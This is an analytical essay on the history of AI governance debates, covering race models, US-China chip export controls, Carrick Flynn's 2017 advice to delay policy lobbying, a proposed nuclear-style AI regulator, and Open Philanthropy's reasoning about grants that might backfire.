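If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends only on its lead. With capabilities of 1.2 and 0.8, the lead is 0.4 and the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, because a rival that took no precautions would only draw level. That leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Averaged over all the leads that could arise at random, the chance is about 52%.

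The same formulas give the following chances of disaster for other cases, all with *µ* = 1.5:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 25% | 40% | 70% |
| Only their own | 33% | 50% | 58% | 75% |
| Everybody's | 30% | 52% | 54% | 75% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, but they help if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A state that spies on its rival's progress may therefore make both more reckless. The researchers recommended building trust, sharing discoveries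 and merging teams, and noted that secrecy about capabilities could get in the way of trust.

They also listed the model's simplifications. Every team feels the same enmity towards every other, no team has a rough estimate of any team's strength, and the teams go straight to the equilibrium instead of reacting to each other over time. They left out enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a catastrophe to a rival's victory, as in the slogan "Better dead than Red".

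Other omissions from the model matter more to the question of whether to warn governments. No team can stop, sign a treaty or submit to inspection, and extra safety always slows a team down. Every team also knows precisely how dangerous its own AI is, so none can make the mistake that officials would make according to the argument, which is to believe in AI's power but discount its risk.

The model also doesn't include governments. Its teams could be states or companies, and a state that takes over its country's AI companies reduces the number of teams but increases the enmity between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies with enmity 0.5 become two national projects with enmity 1. The chance of disaster falls in every row of the table, from 40% to 25% in the first row. If there were only two companies at the start, the chance in that row rises from 0% to 25%. The model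 therefore supports keeping states out only for some starting points, although people sometimes cited it as a reason to do so.

### Talking about a race, and keeping quiet

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge observed that politicians and researchers increasingly described AI as a race for strategic advantage. They argued that this language carries risks separate from those of an actual race, since people who believe they are racing have a reason to cut corners on safety and governance and to treat others as enemies. They asked researchers to help counter such language and suggested presenting AI in ways that encourage collaboration. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the think tank CNAS, similarly argued that the arms race narrative itself creates new dangers.

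The fear of starting a race is a good reason never to tell a minister that AGI will let one country rule the world. It is a weaker reason to avoid talking to governments at all, because an advocate can describe AI as a danger to every country, though the minister may not hear it that way.

Some members of the community tried the collaborative approach. *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, describes a 2018 strategy meeting on AGI and the great powers, attended by about 50 people, including staff of FHI, MIRI, FLI, OpenAI and DeepMind. Participants complained that Americans tended to picture China as a single closed entity with one AI plan, when many agencies with different aims were involved. They recommended starting with cooperation on concrete, low-stakes matters to create habits and institutions that could help later, and they wanted to study whether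 countries could compete over security and control instead of raw capability. The group plainly feared a race, but its members had not been entirely silent on policy, since MIRI had sent comments to the White House when it asked for views on AI in 2016.

The obvious objection to keeping quiet is that other people were talking to the government about AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. The next year Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the Senate that restricting American companies would let Chinese ones get ahead. If officials were hearing about the power of AI anyway, from people with a commercial interest in it, then safety researchers'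 silence didn't keep the idea from them and only made them less likely to hear about the danger.

Defenders of restraint can fairly reply that officials discount what salesmen tell them. One official who looked into Altman's claim decided that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", and the billions did not come. Officials might have believed the same claim from an Oxford philosopher or a prizewinning computer scientist with no contract to win, so the most honest messengers may also be the most likely to start a race.

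### China's plan and the American chip controls

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, was a more likely spur than safety advocates, who had little to do with the plan. It had beaten a South Korean champion at the board game Go in 2016 and the Chinese champion, Ke Jie, two months before the plan appeared. Chinese academics who advised the government compared the first match to Sputnik. President Putin said that September that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and CNAS counted more than a dozen governments with national AI initiatives by April 2019. These states were responding to what AI could already do and to each other, which fits Aschenbrenner's account of the bomb better than the idea that careless warnings start a race.

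The export controls of 7 October 2022 are harder to judge. They stopped American firms such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, and CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called them a landmark in US-China relations. The Wire China (2025) interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials about the origins of the controls.

The existing rivalry between the United States and China is part of the explanation. President Trump's first administration blacklisted the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2019. When that failed, it used an obscure rule to control goods made anywhere in the world with American know-how, which gave later officials the tool they needed. President Biden told his staff to keep the chip controls narrow, but to "go for the jugular" in the broader technological competition with China. He had already approved the controls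 when China fired missiles around Taiwan in August 2022, and a former official said the exercises made them more urgent.

But people close to AI safety also helped design the policy. A congressional commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended chip controls in 2021. So did researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank funded by Open Philanthropy and led at the time by Jason Matheny, formerly of FHI. Flynn himself recommended such controls in a February 2020 CSET paper. Matheny and several colleagues then joined the Biden administration and turned the idea into a rule.

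This is the best evidence that the community helped bring about the rivalry it feared, though not in the way the argument describes. Experts inside and near government proposed the policy themselves; it was not a bad reaction from officials whom someone had set out to frighten with AGI. Some people who worry about AGI defend the policy because a larger American lead might leave more time for safety. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo describes a change closer to the one the community feared. In his account, officials who worried in 2021 and 2022 that anyone might misuse advanced AI came to worry mainly that China would, or that it would reach AGI first. They then tried both to speed American companies up and to slow China down. After ChatGPT, the idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage became popular in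 the administration. Axios reporters, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), found that Biden's senior people privately explained every move as a way to keep China from reaching AGI first.

China responded by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths to the United States. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), Chinese developers paid more for computing power and adapted by building models and software that needed less of it. Bostrom had anticipated something like this in 2011, when he wrote that a country well ahead of its rivals may gain nothing by rushing if they copy each advance and both sides reach more destructive weapons sooner.

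### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The closest match to the third step of the argument came in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI before anyone else.

One of its commissioners, Jacob Helberg, was an adviser to the head of Palantir, a company that sells software to the military, so defence contractors had a voice in it. But five months earlier Aschenbrenner, who had worked for an effective altruist fund and then on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, had published an essay making much the same case to a wide audience in Washington. He wrote that superintelligence was close and could be decisive, and that controlling it was an unsolved problem. He concluded that the United States should race, because a healthy lead would give it time to spend on safety. Rendall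 and colleagues object that he assumed both that China would not go to war to prevent such a lead and that an American government in the lead would choose to spend the time on safety.

It is unknown whether the commissioners got the idea from him. But he took the danger seriously and still wanted to race, the response that people in his circle had long feared from officials. His example suggests that people can want to race even when they understand the danger.

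Congress did not build the project, and the most advanced AI stayed in private hands. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that companies have the strongest motivation and ability to develop it. The American military gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, while Microsoft alone had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, therefore argues that the real race to AGI is among companies, most of them American. People worried about AI had helped start several of them. These companies may be cutting corners much as the 2013 model describes, without a government making them do it.

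### From the 2025 Action Plan to late 2026

Trump's second administration opened its July 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan mainly proposed cutting regulations, building data centres faster and having the government buy more AI. Industry heavily influenced it. Transformer describes close ties between Trump's AI officials and firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and Palantir, and counts more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission to the plan's drafters. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". He and two others also warned that year about officials gambling on superintelligence.

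The attention-hazard argument fits this episode poorly, because several of the officials involved did not believe AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. These officials wanted the world to run on American chips and software, and by that measure selling to China can count as winning. In August 2025 the administration let Nvidia sell China a chip it had banned a few months earlier, in return for 15% of the revenue, and it later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 with conditions. A government convinced that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world would hardly allow these sales, and Rendall and colleagues take them as a sign that Washington has not consistently been racing.

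Beijing does not seem to be racing to AGI either. China's main AI strategy, AI+, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. Its five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" towards general AI, and Transformer reports no move by the state to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a serious national project would need. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Public plans also would not reveal a secret project, and the argument predicts some secrecy. The evidence also comes from a fairly small circle. Transformer's article draws on a paper its writer produced with Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work Rendall and colleagues also rely on.

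In September 2026, amid public calls for a slowdown, Trump answered that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He used the idea of a race to dismiss the warnings, but they had not created his belief in it. American companies and officials had been promoting that idea for years. This harm differs from the one the early community expected, and it is not clear that silence before 2023 would have prevented it. Talk of a race also affects people in China. When the Action Plan came out, during an AI conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said its first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. Rendall and colleagues fear that if such talk persists, China may decide it has to race after all.

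More than eight years after Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh challenged the idea that AI is a contest one country must win, essayists in a 2026 collection from Cambridge's Bennett School are still challenging it. Governments have shown a little interest in cooperation. In 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States and China were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

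## The advice to wait until research had settled what to ask for

Even someone who trusted governments and did not fear a race could have refused to lobby in 2017, because hardly anyone could name a law on advanced AI worth lobbying for. Carrick Flynn (2017) gave the best-known argument for waiting on these grounds in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum that September. He had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year and was managing its AI strategy programme. He told readers who already wanted to work on AI policy that most of them, however talented, would find it hard to contribute directly for the time being.

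### Research first, then lobbying

Flynn defined AI strategy research as the study of how humanity can best get through the transition to a world with advanced AI, including its political, economic, military and ethical sides. He was thinking especially of transformative AI, Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He used "policy implementation" to mean the practical work that follows, such as lobbying, party politics, public communication and deciding who gets money.

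Flynn thought strategy research was stuck because its main questions were badly defined and depended on each other. For example, whether countries will race to build AGI depends partly on how quickly AI improves and how openly researchers publish, and how openly they publish may depend on whether they expect a race. Flynn called separating such questions "disentanglement research", a term he made up for the post. He named Nick Bostrom as a model for this kind of work, and a commenter added Thomas Schelling, who studied nuclear strategy, and the economist Ronald Coase.

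He expected progress to come in this order:

1. Disentanglement research makes the basic concepts clear.
2. Clear concepts give other researchers questions they can study by ordinary methods.
3. Their answers point to a strategy and to specific recommendations.
4. Large numbers of people then work to get governments and companies to adopt the recommendations.

Flynn thought the last step might have to happen in a very short time, so he wanted people to prepare for it years ahead.

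The plan depended on finding people who could do the first step, disentanglement research, and Flynn didn't know how to find them. He had tried it and failed, and had watched much cleverer people struggle with it. The only good sign that someone could do it was having done it before. One reader searched the MIRI and FHI websites for the word "disentanglement", found nothing, and asked for three examples. Another suggested that Bostrom design an essay test for applicants. If people couldn't teach the skill or test for it, they also couldn't estimate how long everyone else would have to wait.

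Jade Leung, who commented on a draft, noticed that Flynn had also left out a step between strategy research and implementation, which is to compare possible policies and work out which would best carry out the strategy. Flynn printed her remark in an endnote. The omission matters because people often discover which uncertainties are important only when they try to write a specific rule.

### Laws that are hard to reverse

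Flynn listed five questions that he thought nobody could yet answer:

- Should intellectual property law for machine learning be tighter or looser?
- Should there be a national AI laboratory?
- Should governments spend more on AI research?
- How should they regulate lethal autonomous weapons?
- Should there be strict liability for AI accidents, so that a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care?

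A wrong answer could do lasting harm because, as he pointed out, it is hard to get a legislature to pass the exact opposite of a law you recently persuaded it to pass.

Many of these policies had sign uncertainty, meaning it was unclear whether achieving them would do good or harm. Strict liability might make developers more careful, or it might drive them to countries without it. Flynn had heard thoughtful people argue, tentatively, that government regulation, competition law and drawing wide attention to AI might be bad, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cybersecurity might be good. He found these arguments counter-intuitive and concluded that rules of thumb from other areas of policy might not work for AI.

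The case for waiting is strong under certain conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law has a 60% chance of improving the world by 10 units and a 40% chance of making it worse by 10. Passing it today is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units on average. If research will show which outcome to expect, supporters can wait and pass the law only if it would help, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 units on average. But if there is only a probability *p* that the legislature will still be willing to act when the research is finished, waiting is worth 6*p*, which beats acting now only if *p* is more than a third. Waiting is worth less still if the research may never give an answer, or if someone else may get a worse law passed in the meantime. There is also much less reason to wait if the legislature could easily repeal a bad law.

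Flynn did think three recommendations to governments were safe: fund safety research, commit to a principle that AI should serve the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added that governments could jointly fund research projects based in fairly neutral countries and open to any country that wanted to join. Miles Brundage, another reviewer, worried that big new projects might leak information and make AI more political. He suggested that governments could instead give money and computing hardware to existing developers who let inspectors in. He also said that there were many imaginable ways to avoid an arms race and that nobody really knew which was best. Flynn's list was therefore safe partly because it left difficult choices open, such as how to avoid an arms race.

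In the meantime, Flynn told readers to build their skills and get into positions of influence, especially in the US federal government. He also mentioned technology companies, think tanks, lobbying and electoral politics, so he was not asking people to stay out of politics for good. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, offered coaching to anyone who wanted to follow this path.

### Whose view it was

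Twelve people commented on drafts, including Allan Dafoe of FHI. Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser also commented, and both by then worked at Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, which separately weighed the risk that policy grants might do harm. Flynn wrote in a personal capacity and warned readers not to assume the reviewers endorsed anything in the post. He called it his current best guess and said he wouldn't be surprised if his views changed.

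Some reviewers doubted that disentanglement was as central as he claimed. He thought the disagreement was really over how many well-defined questions remained and how much answering them would help in making good recommendations. One reviewer also thought his list of safe policies might be controversial. The "wide consensus" he reported was therefore about not proposing policies too early, and people agreed less about what to do first. His sharpest critic in the comments accepted that this consensus existed.

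The post is now labeled "No longer endorsed", without a date or explanation, so it's unclear whether Flynn changed his mind about the argument or only thought the advice was out of date.

### Criteria for policies nobody had written

FHI had begun this kind of research before Flynn's post. The first version of a paper he wrote with two colleagues dates from 2016. In the later version, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, assumed that superintelligence might arrive this century and asked what a good policy for that situation would have to achieve. They called the answers "desiderata", or desirable features, and sorted them under four headings:

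| Heading | Desirable features |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Quick progress that leads to safe superintelligence; techniques to make it behave as intended; drastic action if countries would otherwise fail catastrophically to cooperate; little chaos or conflict |
| Allocation | Some benefit for everyone exposed to the risk; money for widely acceptable causes once they cost a tiny share of resources; no needless upheaval in who holds wealth and power |
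| Population | No mistreatment of digital minds that can feel; coordinated decisions about creating new beings |
| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding; an ability to decide quickly; rules that can adapt |

They asked how superintelligence should change the position of someone who starts from any political ideology, without choosing between ideologies. For example, they wrote the importance a person should give economic equality in new circumstances *Y* as a function, *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*), of the importance *X* that the person gives it today. They looked for cases where the function moves people with different starting points in the same direction, and compared the result to a vector field, a map with an arrow at every point.

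Their example of a basic income shows how this works. Paying $40,000 a year to each of the 7.6 billion people then alive would cost about $304 trillion, nearly four times the world's output in 2017. If the economy grew 75-fold, the same payment would take only 5% of output. People who care a little about poverty and people who care a great deal might both reject the policy today and support it then.

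The criteria help less with Flynn's open questions. A national AI laboratory might give a government the power to prevent a catastrophe, which counts in its favour under efficiency, but it might also concentrate power, which counts against it under allocation. The paper gives no rule for weighing the two. It is more useful on liability. Bostrom and colleagues argued that people exposed to a serious risk should get some benefit in advance, because nobody can compensate the dead. If so, strict liability alone can't deal with an AI that might kill everyone. But they left concrete proposals to "further research", and said each would have to suit the particular government or company it was meant for.

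### Dafoe's map of the field

Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, set out the questions on a larger scale. His research agenda has three parts: what AI will technically be able to do, how governments, companies and publics will compete over it, and what institutions would ideally govern it. He described four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

- It could help a dictatorship become almost impossible to overthrow.
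- It could set off a war between great powers.
- It could have goals that conflict with human values.
- It could intensify competition until everyone had to give up what they cared about in order to keep up.

He deliberately gave no strong advice about which questions to study first, because he thought the community needed many kinds of work and people should specialise.

In an earlier draft, which Flynn quoted in his post, Dafoe divided the agenda into four parts and compared them to the work of building a city. The fourth was policy, meaning the drafting of actual measures. The published agenda includes questions about standards, inspection and enforcement, but it has no separate part for policy. The most complete outline of the field therefore had much the same gap that Leung had seen in Flynn's post.

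Dafoe thought time might be short. He asked readers to imagine that within a year a leading laboratory would conclude that a big push could give it superhuman abilities in important areas in another 6 to 24 months. He also wrote that government and company leaders were already asking for guidance. The abstract for *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk he gave at Stanford's CISAC, warned that solutions were needed by an unknown but "plausibly impending" deadline.

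Very few people were doing this research. Allan Dafoe said in 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview about the new Centre for the Governance of AI at FHI, that "almost a dozen" people were studying the problem. Dafoe (2018), in *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, described the field as in its infancy. A dozen researchers could hardly answer dozens of broad questions by a deadline that might be close, and officials who wanted guidance sooner would get it from someone else. The best defence of the programme is that it also trained people. Someone who has spent years thinking about how countries might verify an agreement on AI can advise a minister at short notice, even if none of their papers contains a plan.

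### Objections from Flynn's readers

A reader from the Washington policy world called klevanoff praised Flynn's post but questioned its central advice. klevanoff described many questions in AI strategy as "wicked problems", meaning problems so tangled that study never fully settles them, and argued that another year of research might not be worth the delay if it made people only slightly more confident.

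Delay also carried risks. People died of disease before governments adopted sanitary standards, and klevanoff thought a late AI policy might be just as harmful as a mediocre one. Meanwhile, other groups, most of them less concerned with rigour or human welfare, would push their own policies and gain influence with officials. China had just published a national AI strategy, and think tanks such as CNAS were hiring AI specialists. Policymakers in Washington had paid little attention to AlphaGo, but they had noticed Putin's recent remark about AI and world power. If the strategists did nothing, klevanoff wrote, governments would still make AI policy, but with less careful thought.

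Flynn's point about irreversible laws also counts against waiting, because a bad law that somebody else gets passed first is just as hard to undo. klevanoff thought the first people to speak could persuade officials to see AI as a question of safety before anyone else presented it as a question of military advantage. Early proposals would also attract criticism that improved them, and people would learn from early mistakes while those could still be reversed. klevanoff asked people only to question the consensus and decide how much uncertainty they would accept, not to act immediately.

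Another reader, who had experience of the medical establishment, objected to the method. This reader argued that ten clever effective altruists who tried to work out from first principles how medicine is run would "hallucinate some nonsense" that someone with years in the field could refute in minutes. Governments and companies are similarly complicated, and AI strategy depends on how they behave. The reader wanted people to learn about institutions by working in them, on less important issues if necessary. Flynn's advice to take government jobs was similar in practice, but Flynn mainly wanted people in place to act once researchers had found a direction, whereas this reader expected the jobs to supply much of the knowledge.

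One commenter asked whether disentanglement could ever make policy goals clear enough, and compared trying to foresee every flaw in a policy to trying to foresee every flaw in an AI's design. The commenter suggested starting, watching what happens and correcting mistakes. This is good advice for a rule that a regulator can revise next year, but much worse for a national AI laboratory, which could set off a race before anyone had time to learn from it.

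### A regulator borrowed from nuclear power

*Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety (written 2019)*, by the policy professional weeatquince (2022), is some evidence that people could have written usable proposals sooner. In 2019, weeatquince drafted these notes as a personal project to show that governments could already adopt concrete policies against the risks of transformative AI. The notes start from British nuclear safety instead of theories about superintelligence. They are rough, and the section on regulation relies largely on memory. They also played no part in the original debate, because weeatquince published them only on 16 December 2022.

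The main proposal was an independent regulator for the technology industry, modelled on Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. Experienced inspectors could enter a company's premises, seize evidence and take it to court, but they would settle most problems with a conversation, as nuclear inspectors do. They would check random samples of a company's projects and code. Before taking certain very risky steps, such as putting driverless cars on public roads, a company would have to prove safety and get permission. Parliament would set broad goals and leave companies to decide how to meet them. For instance, a company would have to show that its driverless car doesn't kill people, but not that the car passes a particular test for recognising pedestrians.

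weeatquince also wanted the inspectors to handle everyday technology safety, because a company that is careless about small things is more likely to have a serious accident. This would let a regulator gain experience years before transformative AI existed.

Other proposals covered research, accidents and long-term planning. One-thousandth of the British research councils' annual budget, or £3 million, would have paid for all the technical AI safety research then under way in the world, according to an estimate based on the budgets of MIRI and two other institutes. Under these proposals, AI companies would share reports of systems behaving unexpectedly, as nuclear operators do. After finding a malfunction, operators at one British nuclear plant learned that an American plant had already dealt with a similar one. The government would also extend its register of national risks, which covered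 only the next five years, to cover at least twenty.

By 2022 weeatquince had doubts about much of this. Security checks for staff at laboratories such as DeepMind might encourage a race, and the system for reporting accidents now seemed useful but not essential. weeatquince was also "very cautious and unsure" about government money for safety research, because it might help make AI more powerful. The writer still enthusiastically supported only the regulator, provided that people could design it well.

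These second thoughts partly support Flynn, since after three years the writer doubted several of their own specific proposals. But one of those was to fund safety research, which Flynn had thought safe enough to recommend at once. The proposal that held up best was for regulation, which Flynn had wanted to postpone. One writer's changes of mind can't settle the argument, but they suggest that people in 2017 could not easily tell which policies were robust.

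### Whether the research ever caught up

Three years after Flynn's post, a reader asked him whether the disentangling had advanced and whether there were now more ways to work on policy, but got no answer in the thread. Within two and a half years of the post, Flynn had recommended controls on chip exports to China, so at least one policy had become clear enough for him to support.

Governments acted before researchers had the rest of the answers. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, the government had settled on a "pro-innovation" strategy by 2022. It told existing regulators to supervise particular uses of AI with a light touch, rather than regulating the technology itself or creating the kind of new regulator weeatquince had imagined. ChatGPT then made AI a subject of everyday politics. When world leaders met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to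 discuss AI safety, the term still had no agreed definition, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) pointed out. The institute looked for lessons in the regulation of other complex technologies, much as weeatquince had done four years earlier.

Britain later planned a law to make AI companies' voluntary safety promises binding. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* found no consensus on which risks were most pressing and major uncertainty about what the law should require. Flynn had wanted researchers to settle such questions before anyone drafted a bill, but politicians were planning legislation while researchers were still working on them. The order he proposed was therefore a poor forecast, though his prediction that people might have to mobilise at short notice was much more accurate.

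Legislators can get around his problem by writing a law that doesn't need all the answers. *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, a proposal from the same think tank, recommended a national laboratory called AI Sentinel that would study and test advanced AI and advise a British and an international regulator. Its designers expected regulation to remain a research problem indefinitely, so they wanted researchers and regulators to work closely from the start. weeatquince's regulator had a similar advantage, because inspectors working towards broad goals can change their methods without a new act of parliament. Such a body can correct many of the mistakes that Flynn feared a legislature would make permanent. Founding one still takes a political decision that is hard to reverse, and a badly led regulator with wide powers could do a lot of damage before anyone replaced it.

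## How the largest funder reasoned about grants that might do harm

Carrick Flynn could advise people to wait, but Open Philanthropy had to decide which groups to fund in the meantime. Few other foundations funded work on advanced AI, so a group that wanted to lobby for a law would probably have needed Open Philanthropy's support. Luke Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI and now ran the foundation's AI governance grantmaking, explained its reasoning publicly in 2020 in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*.

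He began with a case in which philanthropy had helped change policy. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, and there were more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a Harvard study of what might happen to the weapons, by Ash Carter and others. Carter briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who built a consensus among their colleagues within about a month. By 2013 the resulting programme had helped former Soviet states get rid of more than 7,600 warheads. The senators and their staff were already working on a similar plan when they met Carter, so the study may deserve only part of the credit.

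Muehlhauser used the story only to show that governing a technology well can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk. An important difference from AI is that hardly anyone doubted that securing stray warheads would do good.

### A grant that might backfire

Muehlhauser wrote that it was difficult to find an "intermediate goal", such as a law or an institution, that would clearly improve how transformative AI turned out. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it might also give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperating. Faster AI progress might make politics less bitter by making everyone richer, or it might leave too little time to work out how to keep AI safe. In each case he was unsure whether anyone could achieve the goal and whether achieving it would be good or bad. Flynn had worried about the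 same sign uncertainty, and Muehlhauser showed how it affects the value of a grant.

He compared two grants of $1 million each, measuring their results in units of social benefit:

| | Chance of +100 units | Chance of no effect | Chance of −100 units | Average benefit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant that can only fail | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| Grant that can also do harm | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |

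The second grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm. It still helps on average, but each unit of benefit costs twice as much. Open Philanthropy practised what it called hits-based giving, which means backing risky projects and expecting a few big successes to make up for many failures. That approach can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing but far fewer that do harm, because the successes then have to make up for the damage as well as the wasted money.

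The foundation also had a minimum standard for how much good each dollar should do, though it was still deciding where to set it for grants aimed at the long-term future. If the standard had been one unit per $40,000, the first grant would have met it and the second would not. With a 40% chance of success, the foundation could have accepted at most a 15% chance of equally large harm. A funder could therefore decline to fund a campaign for regulation while believing that regulation would probably help.

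All of this depends on numbers nobody could measure. If the possible harm in the second grant were twice as large, the grant would be worth nothing on average, and if it were half as large, it would be worth 30 units. The calculation also assigns a value of zero to making no grant, though the world without the grant may still be very dangerous.

Muehlhauser was unsure whether a grant would do good or harm more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other work, such as its grants to technical alignment researchers. This helps explain why the foundation found technical research easier to fund than policy. But he admitted that technical grants could have the same problem, and so could grants to organisations building AI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave money to OpenAI, partly for governance work. Given Scott Alexander's suspicion that OpenAI had set off a race, it was at least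 as hard to judge whether that grant did good or harm as it was for most policy papers.

### When waiting pays

Muehlhauser's example compares making a grant with not making it, and leaves out the option of making it later. The reasoning about Flynn's advice to wait applies here too. Suppose the second grant would pay for a campaign for some law, and research will reveal for certain whether the law would help. If the opportunity survives with probability *q*, waiting is worth *q* × 0.4 × 100 = 40*q* units on average. Acting now is worth 20, so waiting is better only if *q* is more than one half.

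The case for restraint therefore depends on *q* as well as on the risk of doing harm. Two people can agree on every number in the table above and still disagree about lobbying if one expects governments to be more willing to listen in ten years and the other expects AI companies to be rich enough by then to block any law they dislike.

Waiting also has to produce an answer. Let *r* be the probability that it does. Without an answer, the foundation still has a grant worth 20 units on average, so waiting is worth *q* × (40*r* + 20(1 − *r*)), which simplifies to 20*q*(1 + *r*). This is more than 20 only if *q* is greater than 1/(1 + *r*):

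| Chance that research gives the answer (*r*) | How likely the opportunity must be to survive (*q*) |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 50% |
| 75% | More than 57% |
| 50% | More than 67% |
| 25% | More than 80% |
| 0% | Waiting never pays |

For instance, if an opportunity has a 10% chance of disappearing each year, a foundation can justify waiting six years for an answer that is certain to come, since the opportunity has about a 53% chance of lasting that long (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53). If there is only a 50% chance of getting an answer, the foundation can justify waiting three years.

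These figures somewhat understate the value of waiting. A foundation that waits and learns that a law would do harm can spend its million dollars on something else. The same grant might also do twice as much good later if governments start to care about AI, and waiting until the answer was certain would then be the better choice as long as *q* was more than a quarter.

People can also try to raise *q*. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding overregulation of AI in the short term while building governments' ability to deal with it. A state with its own AI experts and good information about the companies can act later, when it knows more. But legislatures have to fund the experts and give agencies the power to demand information, so somebody has to persuade them to do it, which is also policy advocacy.

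### Where the money went

Muehlhauser listed 37 grants that Open Philanthropy had made from 2015 to 2020 at least partly for their effect on AI governance. He also guessed how much of each grant went to that purpose:

| Year | Grants listed | Grants more than 90% for AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 0 |
| 2016 | 4 | 1 |
| 2017 | 6 | 3 |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 |
| 2019 | 2 | 1 |
| 2020 | 17 | 14 |

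The number of grants is a poor guide to the amount of money, since one of the two in 2019 founded CSET, the Washington think tank. But the list shows that the foundation was doing more on governance by 2020, even though it remained unsure which laws to support. It gave mainly to universities and think tanks, for four purposes:

- Research into how AI might develop and which intermediate goals were worth pursuing, such as the work of FHI's governance team.
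- Research and advocacy for the few goals that the foundation already thought worthwhile.
- Scholarships, career advice and other help for people entering the field.
- Training and advice for governments and companies, for example through the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington.

The second purpose means Open Philanthropy did not rule out advocacy. It supported developing better methods for establishing that an advanced AI system is safe and secure, and making people more aware of how difficult this is. It funded a report on the subject by Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, and colleagues. Better testing is useful almost whatever happens with AI, so there was little uncertainty about whether pursuing these goals would help or harm. Doing so also placed much lighter demands on AI companies than a binding law would have.

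Two of the recipients, FLI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), campaigned publicly on other issues. Muehlhauser guessed that less than 35% of each grant to FLI supported AI governance. He had no concrete list of good intermediate goals, because his expectations about their effects kept changing. He named some work by others that he suspected had helped, but he presumed each piece had helped only very slightly, and he was usually still a little unsure whether it had done more good than harm.

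### Three bottlenecks

In July 2021 he wrote again, this time for effective altruists. Muehlhauser (2021), in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, said that Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good grants in this area. His readers were mostly longtermists, people who think that improving the far future is especially important. He blamed three bottlenecks:

1. There were very few longtermists, perhaps a few thousand in the world, and even fewer with the skills for AI governance.
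2. Nobody had a clear enough view of the future to know which intermediate goals were worth the money, or even which would do more good than harm.
3. It was hard to design research projects that would answer this question if the researchers weren't longtermists themselves, because they would approach the same subject differently.

Each of these problems made the others harder to solve. If the foundation had known which goals were good, it could have paid any competent person to pursue them. It needed research to find out, but outsiders couldn't easily do that research and there weren't enough insiders.

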